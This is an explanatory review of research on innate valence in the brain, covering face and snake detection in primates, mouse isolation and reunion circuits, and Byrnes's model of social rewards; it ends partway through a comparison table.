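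A simulation gives another reason why the cortex might not learn mainly from reward. In *Cortex and subcortex play distinct roles over learning*, Farrell and Toyoizumi (2026) had an agent make choices in a branching maze where the reward moved halfway through. The agent had a simple learner that stored values and a planner that could remember only some of the paths. Remembering the paths that led to the current reward usually worked better while the reward stayed put, but remembering the general layout worked better just after the reward moved. An animal whose needs change often might therefore benefit from a cortex that learns the layout of the world and leaves much of the learning about reward to other circuits. The simulation doesn't show that the cortex works this way.

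Some of what Byrnes's proposal requires is well established. Animals learn to react to cues that predict an event, as Pavlov's dogs did when they salivated before food arrived. Experience can change how quickly AgRP neurons respond to food, so learned predictions probably reach the hypothalamus. The cortex also appears to contribute to dopamine responses. In the work on learning without reward, silencing part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, disrupted the dopamine response to a cue whose value the animals had to infer.

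It is still a conjecture that the brain has separate predictors for different innate reactions, that the reactions themselves train these predictors, and that the predictors respond to passing thoughts in the same way as to things in view. One test would be to find neurons in the amygdala that predict a particular reaction, then block the signal that indicates the reaction while leaving dopamine alone. If Byrnes is right, those neurons should stop learning.

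### Does the brain do reinforcement learning?

Some neuroscientists object to describing any of this as reinforcement learning. Byrnes has summarised his argument about it with one of them, Eli Sennesh, though he notes that Sennesh doesn't necessarily endorse the summary. Sennesh's first objection is that the term suggests reward is something in the environment, like points in a game, when the brain has to construct it from internal signals. His second is that the term implies the brain maximises an exponentially discounted sum of future rewards, as agents do in the homeostatic theory.

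Byrnes replies that if someone published code that worked like the brain, AI researchers would call it reinforcement learning and use it on reinforcement learning problems. He also points out that psychologists used the term first. Edward Thorndike, who studied cats escaping from puzzle boxes, proposed that animals repeat actions that lead to good outcomes and give up those that lead to bad ones. Byrnes thinks the brain does reinforcement learning in this broad sense, but agrees that it doesn't if the term covers only the algorithms AI researchers currently publish under that name.

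Sennesh's first objection is mostly about terminology, because the homeostatic theory already calculates reward from the state of the body and still uses the mathematics of reinforcement learning. The second is partly factual. An animal could learn from prediction errors without maximising any discounted sum of rewards, and the dopamine recordings don't show whether animals maximise one.

Reinforcement learning is also probably not the only way the brain learns. Edward Tolman and others showed decades ago that animals exploring without any reward learn about their surroundings and use that knowledge later. Byrnes's account depends on this kind of learning, because the predictors would have little useful input if the cortex had not already learned to represent a cake.

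## Faces and snakes: the disputed case of primates

Most of the evidence for innate judgements about sights comes from mice, whose eyes connect to the brain differently from those of primates. Most of the output neurons of a rodent's retina connect to the superior colliculus, but in primates only about 5% to 10% do, according to Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*. About 90% connect to the lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that passes signals on to the primary visual cortex, and that cortex sends many fibres down to the colliculus. The sight of a face or a snake could therefore reach a monkey's colliculus straight from the eye or through the cortex. If only the route through the cortex works, it is doubtful that a healthy primate ever judges sights without using its cortex.

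What the colliculus does with the signal also matters. Animals look hard at both food and predators, so turning the eyes towards something shows attention but is not enough to show valence.

### Newborn babies and faces

Newborns turn to follow patterns that resemble a face. In an influential 1991 theory, John Morton and Mark Johnson attributed this tracking to a mechanism below the cortex that directs a baby's attention to faces. This gives the cortex plenty of faces to learn from before it takes over. The early mechanism could be quite crude, because few other things near a newborn look even roughly like a face.

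Critics have mostly questioned what the babies are responding to. In a 2018 letter, Margaret Livingstone's group at Harvard supports the idea that subcortical processes drive early face looking, but rejects the idea that the brain contains a template of a face. More general biases might be enough to explain the preference. For example, the visual system responds differently to the upper and lower parts of the visual field, which could favour any pattern with more detail near the top. Babies would then have an innate preference that isn't specific to faces.

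Either way, tracking shows only that faces attract attention. If newborns learned to suck harder on a pacifier because this brought a face into view, that would be evidence that they also find faces good.

### Monkeys raised without faces

Adult macaques have "face patches", areas of the temporal cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) tested whether these areas need experience of faces to develop. Human carers wore welding masks while they bottle-fed, played with and cuddled baby macaques (*Face Value*, Harvard Medical School). The monkeys saw no human or monkey faces for the first year of their lives.

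Brain scans showed that the monkeys raised without seeing faces lacked face patches, although they had developed areas for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places. When they later saw faces, their face areas never became as strong as those of normally reared monkeys. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* (Arcaro and Livingstone, 2024) argues that the cortex begins with general maps, such as a map of visual space, and that experience turns parts of these maps into specialised areas. Young monkeys that learned to tell human symbols apart also developed areas for those symbols in consistent places, although evolution can't have prepared them for human symbols.

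All this fits Byrnes's view that the cortex learns from scratch within an innate wiring plan, but one finding complicates it. In *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity*, people blind from birth explored 3D-printed faces with their hands, and part of their fusiform gyrus, where sighted people have a face area, responded selectively to the faces. Such an area can evidently develop without sight. But these people may have learned about faces by touch, so the result doesn't show that the area can develop without any experience of faces.

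Where the monkeys looked matters more for Morton and Johnson's theory. Normally reared monkeys looked mostly at faces even before their face patches had formed, so something other than the patches must have been attracting their gaze. The monkeys raised without seeing faces looked mostly at hands, which suggests that looking at faces also depends on experience.

Other experiments suggest that monkeys do have an innate interest in faces. *Face processing in animal models* describes Japanese macaques that still preferred faces after several months without seeing any, and three-week-old rhesus macaques with a similar early sensitivity. Perhaps the Harvard monkeys had learned to care about hands because hands fed and held them, and this outweighed a weaker innate interest in faces. The Japanese macaques' lasting preference counts against another possible explanation, that the innate interest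 fades when monkeys see no faces.

### A preference for faces in the colliculus

The colliculus controls eye movements, so it is the obvious place to look for a subcortical mechanism that directs attention to faces, if one exists. Nguyen, Matsumoto and colleagues, in a laboratory at the University of Toyama in Japan, found some promising signs when they recorded from 605 neurons in the upper layers of the monkey colliculus (*Neuronal responses to face-like and facial stimuli in the monkey superior colliculus*, 2014). Of these neurons, 216 responded to pictures, and the quickest responses were to face-like patterns made of three dark blobs on a bright oval. The laboratory later proposed that the colliculus might be an innate face detector (*A Prototypical Template for Rapid Face Detection*, 2020).

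Yu, Katz and colleagues (2024) tested the idea more directly in *Short-latency preference for faces in primate superior colliculus depends on visual cortex*. Their 2023 preprint, *Short-latency preference for faces in the primate superior colliculus*, describes recordings from 222 neurons in two adult macaques. The monkeys looked at the centre of a screen while pictures appeared off to one side. The pictures showed faces, bodies, hands, fruit and vegetables, or human-made objects, with 30 in each set. The researchers matched the five sets for contrast, size and the amount of coarse and fine detail, so that differences in these properties couldn't explain a preference for faces.

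The neurons began to respond about 40 milliseconds after a picture appeared. By 60 milliseconds, about half of them distinguished between the categories, and almost all of these responded more strongly to faces. Neurons in the temporal cortex usually take 80 to 100 milliseconds to distinguish faces from other pictures. A computer program could do so with 80% accuracy using the activity of the collicular neurons at 60 milliseconds.

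The early signal was fairly coarse. Between 40 and 80 milliseconds, the program distinguished upright faces from upside-down ones with only 59% accuracy, when guessing would give 50%. A template for the arrangement of eyes and mouth would presumably have done better.

Yu and colleagues then injected a drug to silence part of the lateral geniculate nucleus. The collicular neurons almost stopped responding to pictures of any kind. If the preference came straight from the retina, it should have survived. Nobody has found fibres running from this nucleus to the colliculus in primates, so the signals most likely pass through the primary visual cortex.

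A simple model of the early visual cortex, made of filters that respond to edges of different sizes and angles, could also tell faces from other pictures with about 80% accuracy. A model of the geniculate nucleus did much worse. The early visual cortex therefore seems to provide enough information to detect a face, long before the face patches respond. But the researchers trained the model on labelled pictures, so its accuracy doesn't show that a brain starts life with the right connections.

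The monkeys' preference may be learned as well, since they were adults that had seen faces for years. The colliculus in Zhang and colleagues' rats came to respond more strongly to a flash that preceded dopamine release. Something similar could happen with faces, which often precede food or company in a young monkey's life.

### What the direct route contributes

Silencing the geniculate nucleus in this experiment might have left the collicular neurons unable to fire. To check, Katz and colleagues recorded the neurons' bursts of activity around eye movements as well as their responses to pictures. The responses to pictures fell by 98%, from about 43 spikes per second to less than one, while the bursts barely changed.

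The loss extended to the uppermost layers, where the fibres from the retina end. Moving, flickering and looming patterns didn't produce a response either, although looming discs make mice flee. The researchers also silenced parts of the primary visual cortex directly. In the one session where the picture lay entirely within the affected part of the visual field, the responses fell by 95%.

This is strong evidence against an independent face detector in the adult macaque colliculus. A detector that relied only on input from the retina would have kept responding, but almost no responses remained. The direct fibres may still adjust how the colliculus responds to signals from the cortex. Earlier recordings from anaesthetised monkeys found some visual activity in the top layer of the colliculus after a partial block of the geniculate nucleus, so the disagreement may also depend on the animal's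 state or the exact recording site.

The direct fibres might matter more in newborns than in adults, because newborns' visual cortex is immature. The balance between the two routes can change. The colliculus can still respond to sights after monkeys permanently lose the primary visual cortex, as it did in Takakuwa and colleagues' monkeys with blindsight. Katz and colleagues think this may reflect changes in the brain over weeks or months.

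However, the primary visual cortex already contains an orderly map of visual space at birth, so a newborn's response to faces could pass through it too. Morton and Johnson would then be wrong about the anatomy, but could still be right that a crude early mechanism finds faces for the rest of the cortex to learn from. Richard Krauzlis, who led the work on the colliculus, suggests in the National Eye Institute's *NIH researchers discover a new face-detecting brain circuit* (2024) that the adult circuit may serve this function. Vlad Ayzenberg, a psychologist who wasn't involved, told The Transmitter that the same experiment in newborn monkeys would settle the debate.

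### Snakes and the pulvinar

The anthropologist Lynne Isbell has argued that snakes preyed on the earliest primates, and that the advantage of spotting them quickly shaped how primate vision evolved. Her theory predicts that some neurons in the pulvinar are sensitive to snakes. The pulvinar is part of the thalamus, receives signals from the colliculus and connects to the amygdala. Two of its regions, the medial and dorsolateral pulvinar, seem to exist only in primates.

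*Pulvinar neurons reveal neurobiological evidence of past selection for rapid detection* (Van Le, Isbell and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of this prediction in two macaques that had grown up in an enclosure and a laboratory. The researchers believed neither had ever encountered a snake. The monkeys saw four pictures each of snakes, monkey faces, monkey hands and simple shapes. Of the 91 neurons tested with every picture, 37 responded most strongly to snakes, 26 to faces, 17 to hands and 11 to shapes. Among the neurons that responded quickly, the average delay was 55 milliseconds for snakes, shorter than for any other kind of picture. Blurring the snake pictures had little effect on the response, but cutting them up and rearranging the pieces weakened it.

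The comparison included no other animals and no ropes or branches, so some of the neurons may have been responding to any long, curved object, or to anything less familiar than a face or hand. A follow-up, *Monkey Pulvinar Neurons Fire Differentially to Snake Postures*, reports stronger responses to snakes with their mouths open in threat than to snakes in other postures. This makes a simple preference for long objects less likely, though an open mouth may just be more eye-catching.

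The signal may not have bypassed the cortex either. *The Saliency of Snake Scales and Leopard Rosettes to Infants* points out that the pulvinar receives dense input from the visual cortex, which could explain its responses to snakes. The short delay doesn't rule out a route through the cortex. Yu and colleagues found that signals that depend on the visual cortex reach the colliculus within about 40 milliseconds, so they could plausibly reach the pulvinar within 55.

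Isbell's theory that snakes drove the evolution of primate vision predicts that even monkeys that have never met a snake will have neurons that respond strongly to snakes. The recordings fit that prediction, but they don't show that the theory is right. Van Le and colleagues call for similar recordings in many other primates and related mammals. The theory would be more convincing if these neurons responded more strongly in species whose ancestors had lived longer with dangerous snakes.

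Studies of people mostly concern attention. In *Snakes elicit specific neural responses in the human infant brain*, babies aged 7 to 10 months showed larger electrical brain responses to pictures of snakes than to pictures of frogs or caterpillars. The researchers interpret this as increased attention. Van Strien and Isbell (2017), in *Snake scales, partial exposure, and the Snake Detection Theory*, found that close-ups of snake skin produced larger responses in adults than close-ups of lizard skin or bird plumage. These responses came 225 to 300 milliseconds after the picture appeared, so the cortex had plenty of time to process the picture.

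Some experiments with monkeys come closer to measuring valence. In *Neuronal mechanism of innate rapid processing of threating animacy cue in primates*, Van Le and colleagues cite one in which infant capuchin monkeys avoided food near a model snake, while others with damage to the colliculus on both sides still reached for the food. Giving up food to avoid something is good evidence that the animal judges it to be bad. But the damaged monkeys may simply have failed to notice the snake, so the result doesn't show that the colliculus makes the judgement. The paper also cites work in which monkeys with no experience of snakes tended to avoid models of them. This avoidance would reflect innate valence, whichever route the signal took through the brain.

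### The "low road" to the amygdala

Many researchers have proposed that threatening sights reach the primate amygdala quickly through the colliculus and pulvinar, without first passing through the cortex. They often call this route the "low road". In mice, a similar route can trigger freezing.

Luiz Pessoa and Ralph Adolphs argued in 2010 that the brain has "many roads" for evaluating what matters to an animal, rather than a single low road. On their view, routes through the cortex work in parallel with the pulvinar, and speed alone can't show which route carried a signal. The anatomy partly supports this, since the pulvinar and the cortex are connected in both directions. Basso and May (2017), in *Circuits for Action and Cognition*, also report that neurons in the colliculus that send fibres to the pulvinar receive denser input from the cortex, while those that send fibres to the geniculate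 nucleus receive denser input from the retina. The first step of the supposed low road may therefore depend largely on the cortex, as Katz and colleagues' results also suggest.

The strongest evidence for the low road comes from people with blindsight. Isa and colleagues note that some of them show fear responses to things in the blind part of their visual field. One patient, known as TN, could also get some information from faces. These people can't be using the ordinary route through the primary visual cortex, so their brains must have some other way to evaluate what is there.

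That other way may still involve the cortex. *Preserved extrastriate visual network in a monkey with substantial, naturally occurring damage* describes a monkey that had lost much of its primary visual cortex but still responded to faces in two areas where macaques normally have face patches. The experimenters compared faces only with a grey screen, so other pictures might have produced the same activity. Even so, the responses show that visual signals were reaching the temporal cortex. Some fibres run from the geniculate nucleus to other visual areas, bypassing the primary visual cortex.

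The damage may also change which routes the brain uses. Isa and colleagues describe macaques that had lost the primary visual cortex on one side. Silencing the pulvinar on the injured side impaired their eye movements towards targets in the affected half of the view, but silencing it on the healthy side did not. Silencing the geniculate nucleus impaired the movements on both sides. The pulvinar had apparently become more important after the injury. The patients' fear responses are therefore good evidence that a brain can evaluate some sights without its primary visual cortex, but weaker evidence that a healthy brain normally does so.

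*Processing of facial expressions in primate superior colliculus neurons* (Yu, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026), a conference abstract, reports that 10% to 15% of the recorded collicular neurons distinguished between facial expressions after about 50 milliseconds. Most of these responded best to threat or fear. The abstract calls this a missing link in the proposed subcortical pathway. Given the laboratory's earlier results, however, the signal probably reaches the colliculus through the visual cortex. The recordings also can't show whether the neurons mark a threatening face as bad or only as worth looking at.

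### A problem for Byrnes's division

Byrnes places the colliculus in the Steering Subsystem and the primary visual cortex in the Learning Subsystem. But in adult macaques, the colliculus seems to need the primary visual cortex to respond to sights, so his two kinds of visual processing are less separate in primates than in mice.

This may not refute his account. The map in the primary visual cortex exists before birth and keeps the same basic layout throughout life, so an innate circuit could use its signals in much the same way in every animal. But face patches may never form if the animal sees no faces. An innate circuit might therefore rely on the early visual cortex but not on the later areas that learn to recognise objects. Byrnes would have to redraw his boundary within the visual system, much as the taste experiments may require him to do for the insula.

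A better test would measure valence directly. Experimenters could silence the part of a monkey's primary visual cortex that covers one area of the visual field, show a looming disc in that area, and see whether the monkey later avoids the place where the disc appeared. If it does, some route that bypasses the silenced cortex must be carrying the evaluation.

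## Company and other people's feelings: valence that needs learned concepts

An innate circuit can respond to a shadow or a bitter taste because a sense organ detects a cue that often accompanies danger. Being alone might be almost as easy to detect, since company brings sounds, smells and touch. A friend's pride is much harder to detect because it has no smell or shape of its own. A person has to understand what the friend thinks before the friend's pride can make them feel good.

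### After a day alone

Mice prefer to live in groups, and after being alone they spend more time than usual with other mice. They may do this because company is pleasant, because isolation is unpleasant, or both. In *Dorsal Raphe Dopamine Neurons Represent the Experience of Social Isolation*, Matthews, Nieh and colleagues (2016) studied dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe nucleus of the brainstem that may make isolation unpleasant. These neurons are separate from the better-known dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area.

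Male mice that had spent 24 hours alone had stronger excitatory connections onto dopamine neurons in the dorsal raphe than mice that had stayed in their group. Moving a whole group to a new cage had no detectable effect, so the change probably came from being alone rather than from the move. Isolation didn't detectably change connections onto dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area.

Activating the dorsal raphe neurons with light made mice that lived in groups spend more time near a young mouse under a wire cup. But they didn't learn to switch the light on, and they avoided places where they had received it. Activating the ventral tegmental neurons also makes mice more sociable, but mice will work for that stimulation. Matthews and colleagues therefore say the dorsal raphe neurons produce an aversive, "loneliness-like" state that makes the animal look for company. Silencing the neurons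 made no difference to mice that lived in groups, but it made mice less interested in company after a day alone, which normally makes them more interested.

In recordings, the neurons became much more active when an isolated mouse first touched or sniffed another mouse, which is when loneliness should begin to end. If their activity is always aversive, meeting a companion should be unpleasant. But the place tests had no other mouse in them, so the activity may be aversive only when there is nobody to approach. Different fibres may also carry the two effects. *Separable dorsal raphe dopamine projections mimic the facets of a loneliness-like state* (Lee, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) attributes different parts of the state to different projections from these neurons.

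Among the isolated mice, those that had lived with more cagemates had stronger connections onto the neurons. The effect of activating or silencing the neurons also depended on a mouse's rank in its group.

### Isolation and reunion in the hypothalamus

Liu, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *A hypothalamic circuit underlying the dynamic control of social homeostasis*, looked for neurons that do for company what AgRP and POMC neurons do for food. They used adult female mice, because males that have been alone often fight or try to mate. They separated sisters for up to five days and then put them back together for ten minutes. The longer the mice had been apart, the more time they spent interacting, although the effect levelled off after five days. An hour of company satisfied the need built up over five days. The isolated mice weren't more anxious or more interested in objects, so the need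 seems to be specifically social. The rebound in social interaction varied a lot between strains, from strong in FVB mice to weak in BALB/c mice.

Liu and colleagues then recorded from the medial preoptic nucleus, at the front of the hypothalamus. Some neurons there, which they call isolation neurons, were active while a mouse was alone, went quiet soon after a companion arrived, and became active again when the companion left. A separate group, the reunion neurons, did the opposite. In both strains recorded, mice with more active isolation neurons had a bigger rebound.

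Activating the isolation neurons made group-housed mice seek more contact, and silencing them in isolated mice reduced the rebound. In place preference tests, eight mice avoided the chamber where light activated their isolation neurons, and seven preferred the chamber where it activated their reunion neurons. So isolation has negative valence and reunion has positive valence in the behavioural sense, at least when experimenters imitate them this way. Activating the reunion neurons also reduced the rebound, as expected if they signal that the mouse has had enough company. Silencing them didn't increase the rebound, perhaps because the method missed many of the neurons, or because something else can also satisfy the need.

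Like hunger neurons, the isolation neurons have an effect that outlasts their activity. When the researchers activated them before a reunion and then stopped, the mice still sought more contact, and longer activation led to more contact.

An unpleasant state is evidently not enough by itself to make a mouse seek company. Stimulating the isolation neurons' fibres to the lateral habenula, a region that processes unpleasant events, made mice avoid a place without making them more sociable. Stimulating the fibres to the arcuate nucleus made mice eat less, but they neither avoided the place nor became more sociable.

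About 80% of the reunion neurons are inhibitory, and some connect directly to the isolation neurons, which may be how a companion's arrival quiets the isolation neurons. The reunion neurons also send many fibres to the ventral tegmental area, and dopamine rises in the nucleus accumbens when mice are reunited. An innate signal of company could plausibly train learned preferences this way, though Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the dopamine rise depends on the reunion neurons.

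### How a mouse detects company

Blind and sighted FVB mice had similar rebounds, so sight contributes little. Liu and colleagues separated sisters for three days with a perforated divider that let them hear and smell each other. When the divider came out, the sisters interacted about as much as mice that had been completely alone. Mice with a genetic fault in detecting pheromones by direct contact behaved normally.

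The remaining possibility was touch. Mice injected with a drug that dulls the skin's touch nerves took longer to satisfy their need for company. Mice that developed without certain touch neurons had a weaker rebound after isolation, as though it had affected them less.

Harry Harlow found that infant monkeys separated from their mothers clung to a cloth-covered dummy rather than a wire one. Liu and colleagues adapted the experiment for mice, using one bare tunnel and one lined with soft cloth. After a day alone, FVB mice went through the cloth tunnel more often. Thirty trips through it also reduced their rebound, while thirty trips through the bare tunnel did not. During the trips, the cloth inhibited more than 90% of the isolation neurons and excited about 35% of the reunion neurons, but the samples were small (15 and 27 neurons, respectively). Mice of the other strain, C57, didn't prefer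 the cloth, so touch may matter less to them.

Soft contact can therefore partly satisfy a mouse's need for company even when the mouse is alone. The innate circuit seems to rely on this simple cue, much as the escape circuit relies on a dark shape that grows. Learning may still play some part, because the reunion neurons responded more specifically to a reunion than to a strange female or a pup, and a mouse has to learn which mice are familiar. The isolation neurons also receive input from areas involved in learning, including part of the prefrontal cortex and the hippocampus.

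### Shame from stimulating the hypothalamus

Evidence that the human hypothalamus is involved in more complicated social emotions comes from very few people. *Complex negative emotions induced by electrical stimulation of the human hypothalamus* (Parvizi, Veit and colleagues, 2022) describes a single patient with electrodes in 170 brain regions. In animals, stimulating the ventromedial hypothalamus produces attacks, which researchers have traditionally called "sham rage". Stimulating near this area in the patient produced profound shame, sadness and fear, but no anger. The study used sham stimulation as a control, and the effect depended on the dose, so the patient's expectations are unlikely to explain it.

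Shame usually depends on what someone believes about other people's opinions. It would be surprising if the hypothalamus contained such beliefs, and the experiment's results can be explained without assuming that it does. Single pulses to the hypothalamus also produced responses in the amygdala, the hippocampus, the insula and several parts of the prefrontal cortex. The stimulation may have produced a bad bodily state that the patient's cortex then interpreted as shame. Something like this seems to have happened to another patient, who had bouts of guilt for no apparent reason and looked for a social explanation. Parvizi and colleagues conclude only that the hypothalamus "and its connected structures" have a causal role in emotion.

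A larger dataset covers simpler effects. Neudorfer and colleagues analysed 627 behavioural and autonomic responses (the latter are changes in functions such as heart rate) to stimulation of the hypothalamic region in 58 patients with mild Alzheimer's disease. Different responses came from different places, which shows that the region contains specialised parts, but not that one of them is for shame.

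The review *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), which has not been peer reviewed, goes further by counting compassion and social bonding among the innate drives of Byrnes's Steering Subsystem. It cites cases in which stimulating the midbrain or hypothalamus produced despair, shame or extreme generosity. These cases are compatible with that view, but the people stimulated already had decades of social experience, and triggering a reaction with an electrode doesn't show how the brain normally determines when to produce it.

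### The symbol grounding problem

Suppose someone thinks "my friend is proud of me" and feels good. If Byrnes is right that the cortex learns from scratch, the thought is a pattern of activity among neurons that had no particular meaning at birth. He compares the contents of the cortex to a huge list of unlabelled entries, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823 with confidence 0.184". The pattern for a friend's pride will differ from person to person, so the genome can't specify a connection from it to a reward.

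The symbol grounding problem, as Byrnes calls it, is how an innate circuit can respond to the right learned pattern when nothing marks it as the right one. A pattern's rough location in the cortex isn't enough to identify it. The genome can arrange for one part of the cortex to handle sound and another to handle sight. But hearing that one acquaintance finds you attractive involves the same kinds of information as hearing it about another, even though your reactions can be very different.

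A learned predictor, such as the one for salivation, solves part of the problem, because the taste of cake eventually corrects it. But nobody has a sense organ for another person's feelings, so no comparable sensory signal corrects a prediction about a friend's pride. We still need to explain where the correcting signal comes from.

### Byrnes's proposed answer

Byrnes has worked on this problem since 2019, partly because he hopes designers could one day give AI similar social motives. He has abandoned one answer, and his current one is in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he first posted online and has since revised as a preprint (third version, May 2026).

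It begins with innate detectors for signs of another person, such as a face, voice, gait or touch. Newborns' bias towards following face-like patterns could come from one of these detectors. The detectors can be crude because they only need to switch on a shared signal in the hypothalamus or brainstem, which Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. (A conspecific is a member of the same species.) A learned predictor can then switch the flag on when someone merely thinks about an absent person.

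The innate circuits also need some control over what the cortex is thinking about. If a spider appears while someone is daydreaming about a singer, a predictor could wrongly learn to associate the singer with alarm. Byrnes suggests that the brainstem prevents this by forcing attention onto the spider, which pushes the daydream out of the cortex before the predictor learns. He also thinks that such predictors learn only while the person is attending to real input, not imagining or remembering something.

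The most original step applies the same idea to feelings. Consider an employee whose boss often puts her under stress. Byrnes's model gives her two predictors of her own physical arousal:

- One takes its input from what she sees. It learns that meetings with the boss are stressful for her, so it forecasts arousal when the boss walks in.
- The other takes its input from the cortex's model of her own body. It learns only while she is attending to her body, and what it learns is almost trivial: that the cortical pattern for feeling tense goes with actually being tense.

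When the boss appears, the flag switches on and, for a fraction of a second, stops her attending to her own body. The signals that usually control the cortical model of her body no longer do so, and the model settles into whatever state fits her thoughts about the boss. If the boss looks tense, the pattern for tension becomes active, and the second predictor forecasts tension. Because the flag is on, an innate circuit can treat this forecast as information about the boss.

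The correcting signal therefore comes from the person's own body. She learns what tension is like from being tense, and her brain uses the same predictor to read tension in others. The predictor has to stop learning while it reads other people. Otherwise, every time the boss was tense and she was calm, her calm would correct the predictor, until it no longer responded to other people at all.

Byrnes infers from this that an innate circuit can react to what another person seems to feel, but not directly to what that person sees or thinks. The hypothalamus and brainstem already respond to arousal, warmth and pain, but no innate circuit can use the fact that someone is looking at a saxophone.

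### From sympathy to approval

A forecast that someone else is pleased isn't yet a reward. Byrnes adds an innate variable for whether the other person is a friend or an enemy, and another for how much is at stake in the encounter, which he identifies with a brief surge in one's own arousal. The simplest way to combine them is to multiply:

reward = a × f × p

Here p is how pleased the other person seems (negative if they seem displeased), f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is the surge in arousal. The formula applies only while the flag is on. With made-up numbers, a friendly neighbour (f = 1, a = 1) who seems happy (p = 3) produces a reward of 3. A friendly boss who seems equally happy produces 6 if twice as much is at stake (a = 2). If the neighbour is an enemy instead (f = −1), their happiness produces −3 and their misery (p = −3) produces +3, which is schadenfreude.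 Multiplication is too simple in at least one respect, because Byrnes thinks very high arousal can be unpleasant by itself.

Other circuits would have to set f. Someone who often appears when good things happen, such as a person who brings food, might gradually come to count as a friend.

In two later posts, Byrnes names the rewards that this circuit could produce. Sympathy Reward comes from the sense that another person feels good or bad, so it makes a friend's pleasure rewarding and a friend's suffering unpleasant. Approval Reward comes from the sense that another person feels good or bad about oneself, so it makes a friend's admiration rewarding and their contempt unpleasant.

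Byrnes argues that approval can feel good without the brain detecting who a feeling is about, because the circuit is most active when a person's arousal jumps, as it does when somebody makes eye contact, turns to face them or says "hey". At those moments the other person is nearly always thinking about them, so a pleased expression usually means that the other person is pleased with them. The learned predictors learn this pattern and extend it to thoughts. The thought "my friend is proud of me" then feels good because it resembles many earlier moments when a friend looked over and smiled.

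The regularity isn't perfect, since a friend may look over while upset about something else. If Byrnes is right, people should tend to take such looks personally, especially children whose parents are often upset around them.

Byrnes thinks Approval Reward explains status-seeking, following and enforcing norms, and pride. He doubts that status could be an innate goal, because it is too abstract for the genome to specify. He thinks Approval Reward also explains why people sometimes stand up for a principle when they expect everyone to scorn them for it. Past approval has shaped what they are proud of, but they aren't calculating what will raise their status.

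Compassionate people often care no more than others about being admired, which is surprising if one circuit produces both rewards. Byrnes suggests that people differ in what triggers the circuit. Someone who reacts to eye contact but barely to a voice across the room will mostly learn to want approval. Someone who reacts to distant people but finds eye contact overwhelming, as many autistic people do, will mostly learn sympathy. This predicts that people with generally low arousal, such as thrill-seekers, should care more about status relative to compassion, but he hasn't checked whether they do.

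He has also changed his mind about whose approval people want, from those they admire to those who make an encounter feel important. His example is his nine-year-old, who longed to impress his parents but hardly cared that a four-year-old idolised him. The example fits the old view equally well, because a nine-year-old is unlikely to admire a four-year-old.

### Finding the circuit

All of this is a hypothesis. Byrnes regards the innate detectors and learned predictors as solid, feels "pretty good" about the role of attention, and calls the circuits for particular social drives speculative and "oversimplified at best". He thinks people rarely notice shifts of attention that last a fraction of a second, so introspection can't settle much.

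Tracing connections could be more informative. Byrnes suggests starting with neurons that detect one sign of another animal, such as a face, then finding everything they connect to and testing whether each target is the flag. His best guess is that the flag is in the medial preoptic part of the hypothalamus. A complete wiring diagram of a mouse brain would make the search much easier, and he expects one to be feasible within years.

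If the model is right, detectors for sight, sound, smell and touch should converge on one group of cells, and that group should influence the systems that control attention to the body, which Byrnes thinks may use acetylcholine or serotonin. Another group should receive both the flag and the output of predictors that read the cortex's model of the body, which he tentatively places in the medial prefrontal or cingulate cortex. It would count against the model if each detector led to its own behaviour and the pathways never met, or if the cells where they met had no influence on attention to the body. Finding that a connection is missing would be more informative than finding that it exists, because so many parts of the brain are connected somehow.

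Byrnes expects the visual detectors to be in or near the colliculus. The colliculus is an awkward starting point in primates, because its preference for faces in adult macaques depends on the visual cortex.

The reunion neurons of Liu and colleagues are better candidates for a reward that a companion's presence produces directly than for the flag. They are in about the right place for the flag and respond to a sign of company, but they were fairly specific to reunion. The model needs a signal further upstream that should switch on for any member of the species, including strangers, rivals and young.

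Byrnes cites two kinds of evidence that rodents care about one another: rats chose the arm of a maze that helped another rat, and rats freed a trapped rat only if they were friendly towards it. He points out that neither result requires his circuit. Rats may make a particular squeak when they are happy, and hearing it could be an innate reward.

### Neurons that respond to other animals' fights

The published finding that comes closest to showing that the hypothalamus responds to another animal's state is about aggression. In *Hypothalamic neurons that mirror aggression*, Yang, Bayless and colleagues (2023) recorded from neurons in the ventromedial hypothalamus of male mice. They put a male into another male's cage, which reliably starts a fight, while a third mouse watched through a transparent divider (Neuroscience News, *Scientists Discover Mirror Neurons in Mice and Find They’re Tuned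 to Aggression*). Nearly the same neurons were active in mice that fought and mice that watched.

Mirror neurons are cells that respond both when an animal does something and when it sees another animal do it. Most research on them concerns the primate cortex, so the researchers were surprised to find them in the hypothalamus. A scientist quoted in Careaga's *Mouse Brain Cells Activate When They Witness a Fight* is more cautious about calling these cells mirror neurons. She notes that most evidence links this part of the hypothalamus to producing aggression, whereas mirror neurons are supposed to reflect a cognitive ability. She also suggests testing females, which are aggressive in fewer circumstances.

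The finding partly fits Byrnes's model, because the same neurons respond to an animal's own state and to what it observes in others. But the model also has to include something that tells the two apart, such as the flag. Otherwise, an animal couldn't react differently to its own anger and a rival's. Neurons that respond the same way to both can't make that distinction by themselves.

It's also possible that watching a fight makes a mouse aggressive, in which case the neurons' activity would reflect the observer's own state rather than its perception of another animal's feelings. Recording from observers that show no inclination to fight would help rule this out.

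It is also unclear whether the response depends on learning. Byrnes's predictors train on the animal's own reactions, so a mouse that had never been in a fight or felt aggressive shouldn't have a working predictor for aggression. If such a mouse's neurons responded normally to other mice fighting, an innate detector for the sight or sound of a fight would be the better explanation. Silencing the medial prefrontal and cingulate cortex while a mouse watches a fight would test the model more directly. If the response disappeared, it would probably depend on the kind of learned input Byrnes proposes.

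## Why a learned perceptual system cannot easily carry innate valence

In most of these cases, the judgement that something is good or bad seems to start outside the cortex. Byrnes argues that this is because a system that learns what is in the world is a poor place to attach a built-in judgement. The table below compares the cases. Its last row is only his hypothesis, since nobody has found the circuit.

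| Case | What is detected | Where | Reaction or reward | Does bodily state matter? | Role of the cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead shadow (mice) | A dark shape that expands overhead | Retina and colliculus | Both: mice flee or freeze, and later avoid the place | Little tested in mice | Mice can flee without the visual cortex, but need it to learn to ignore the shadow |
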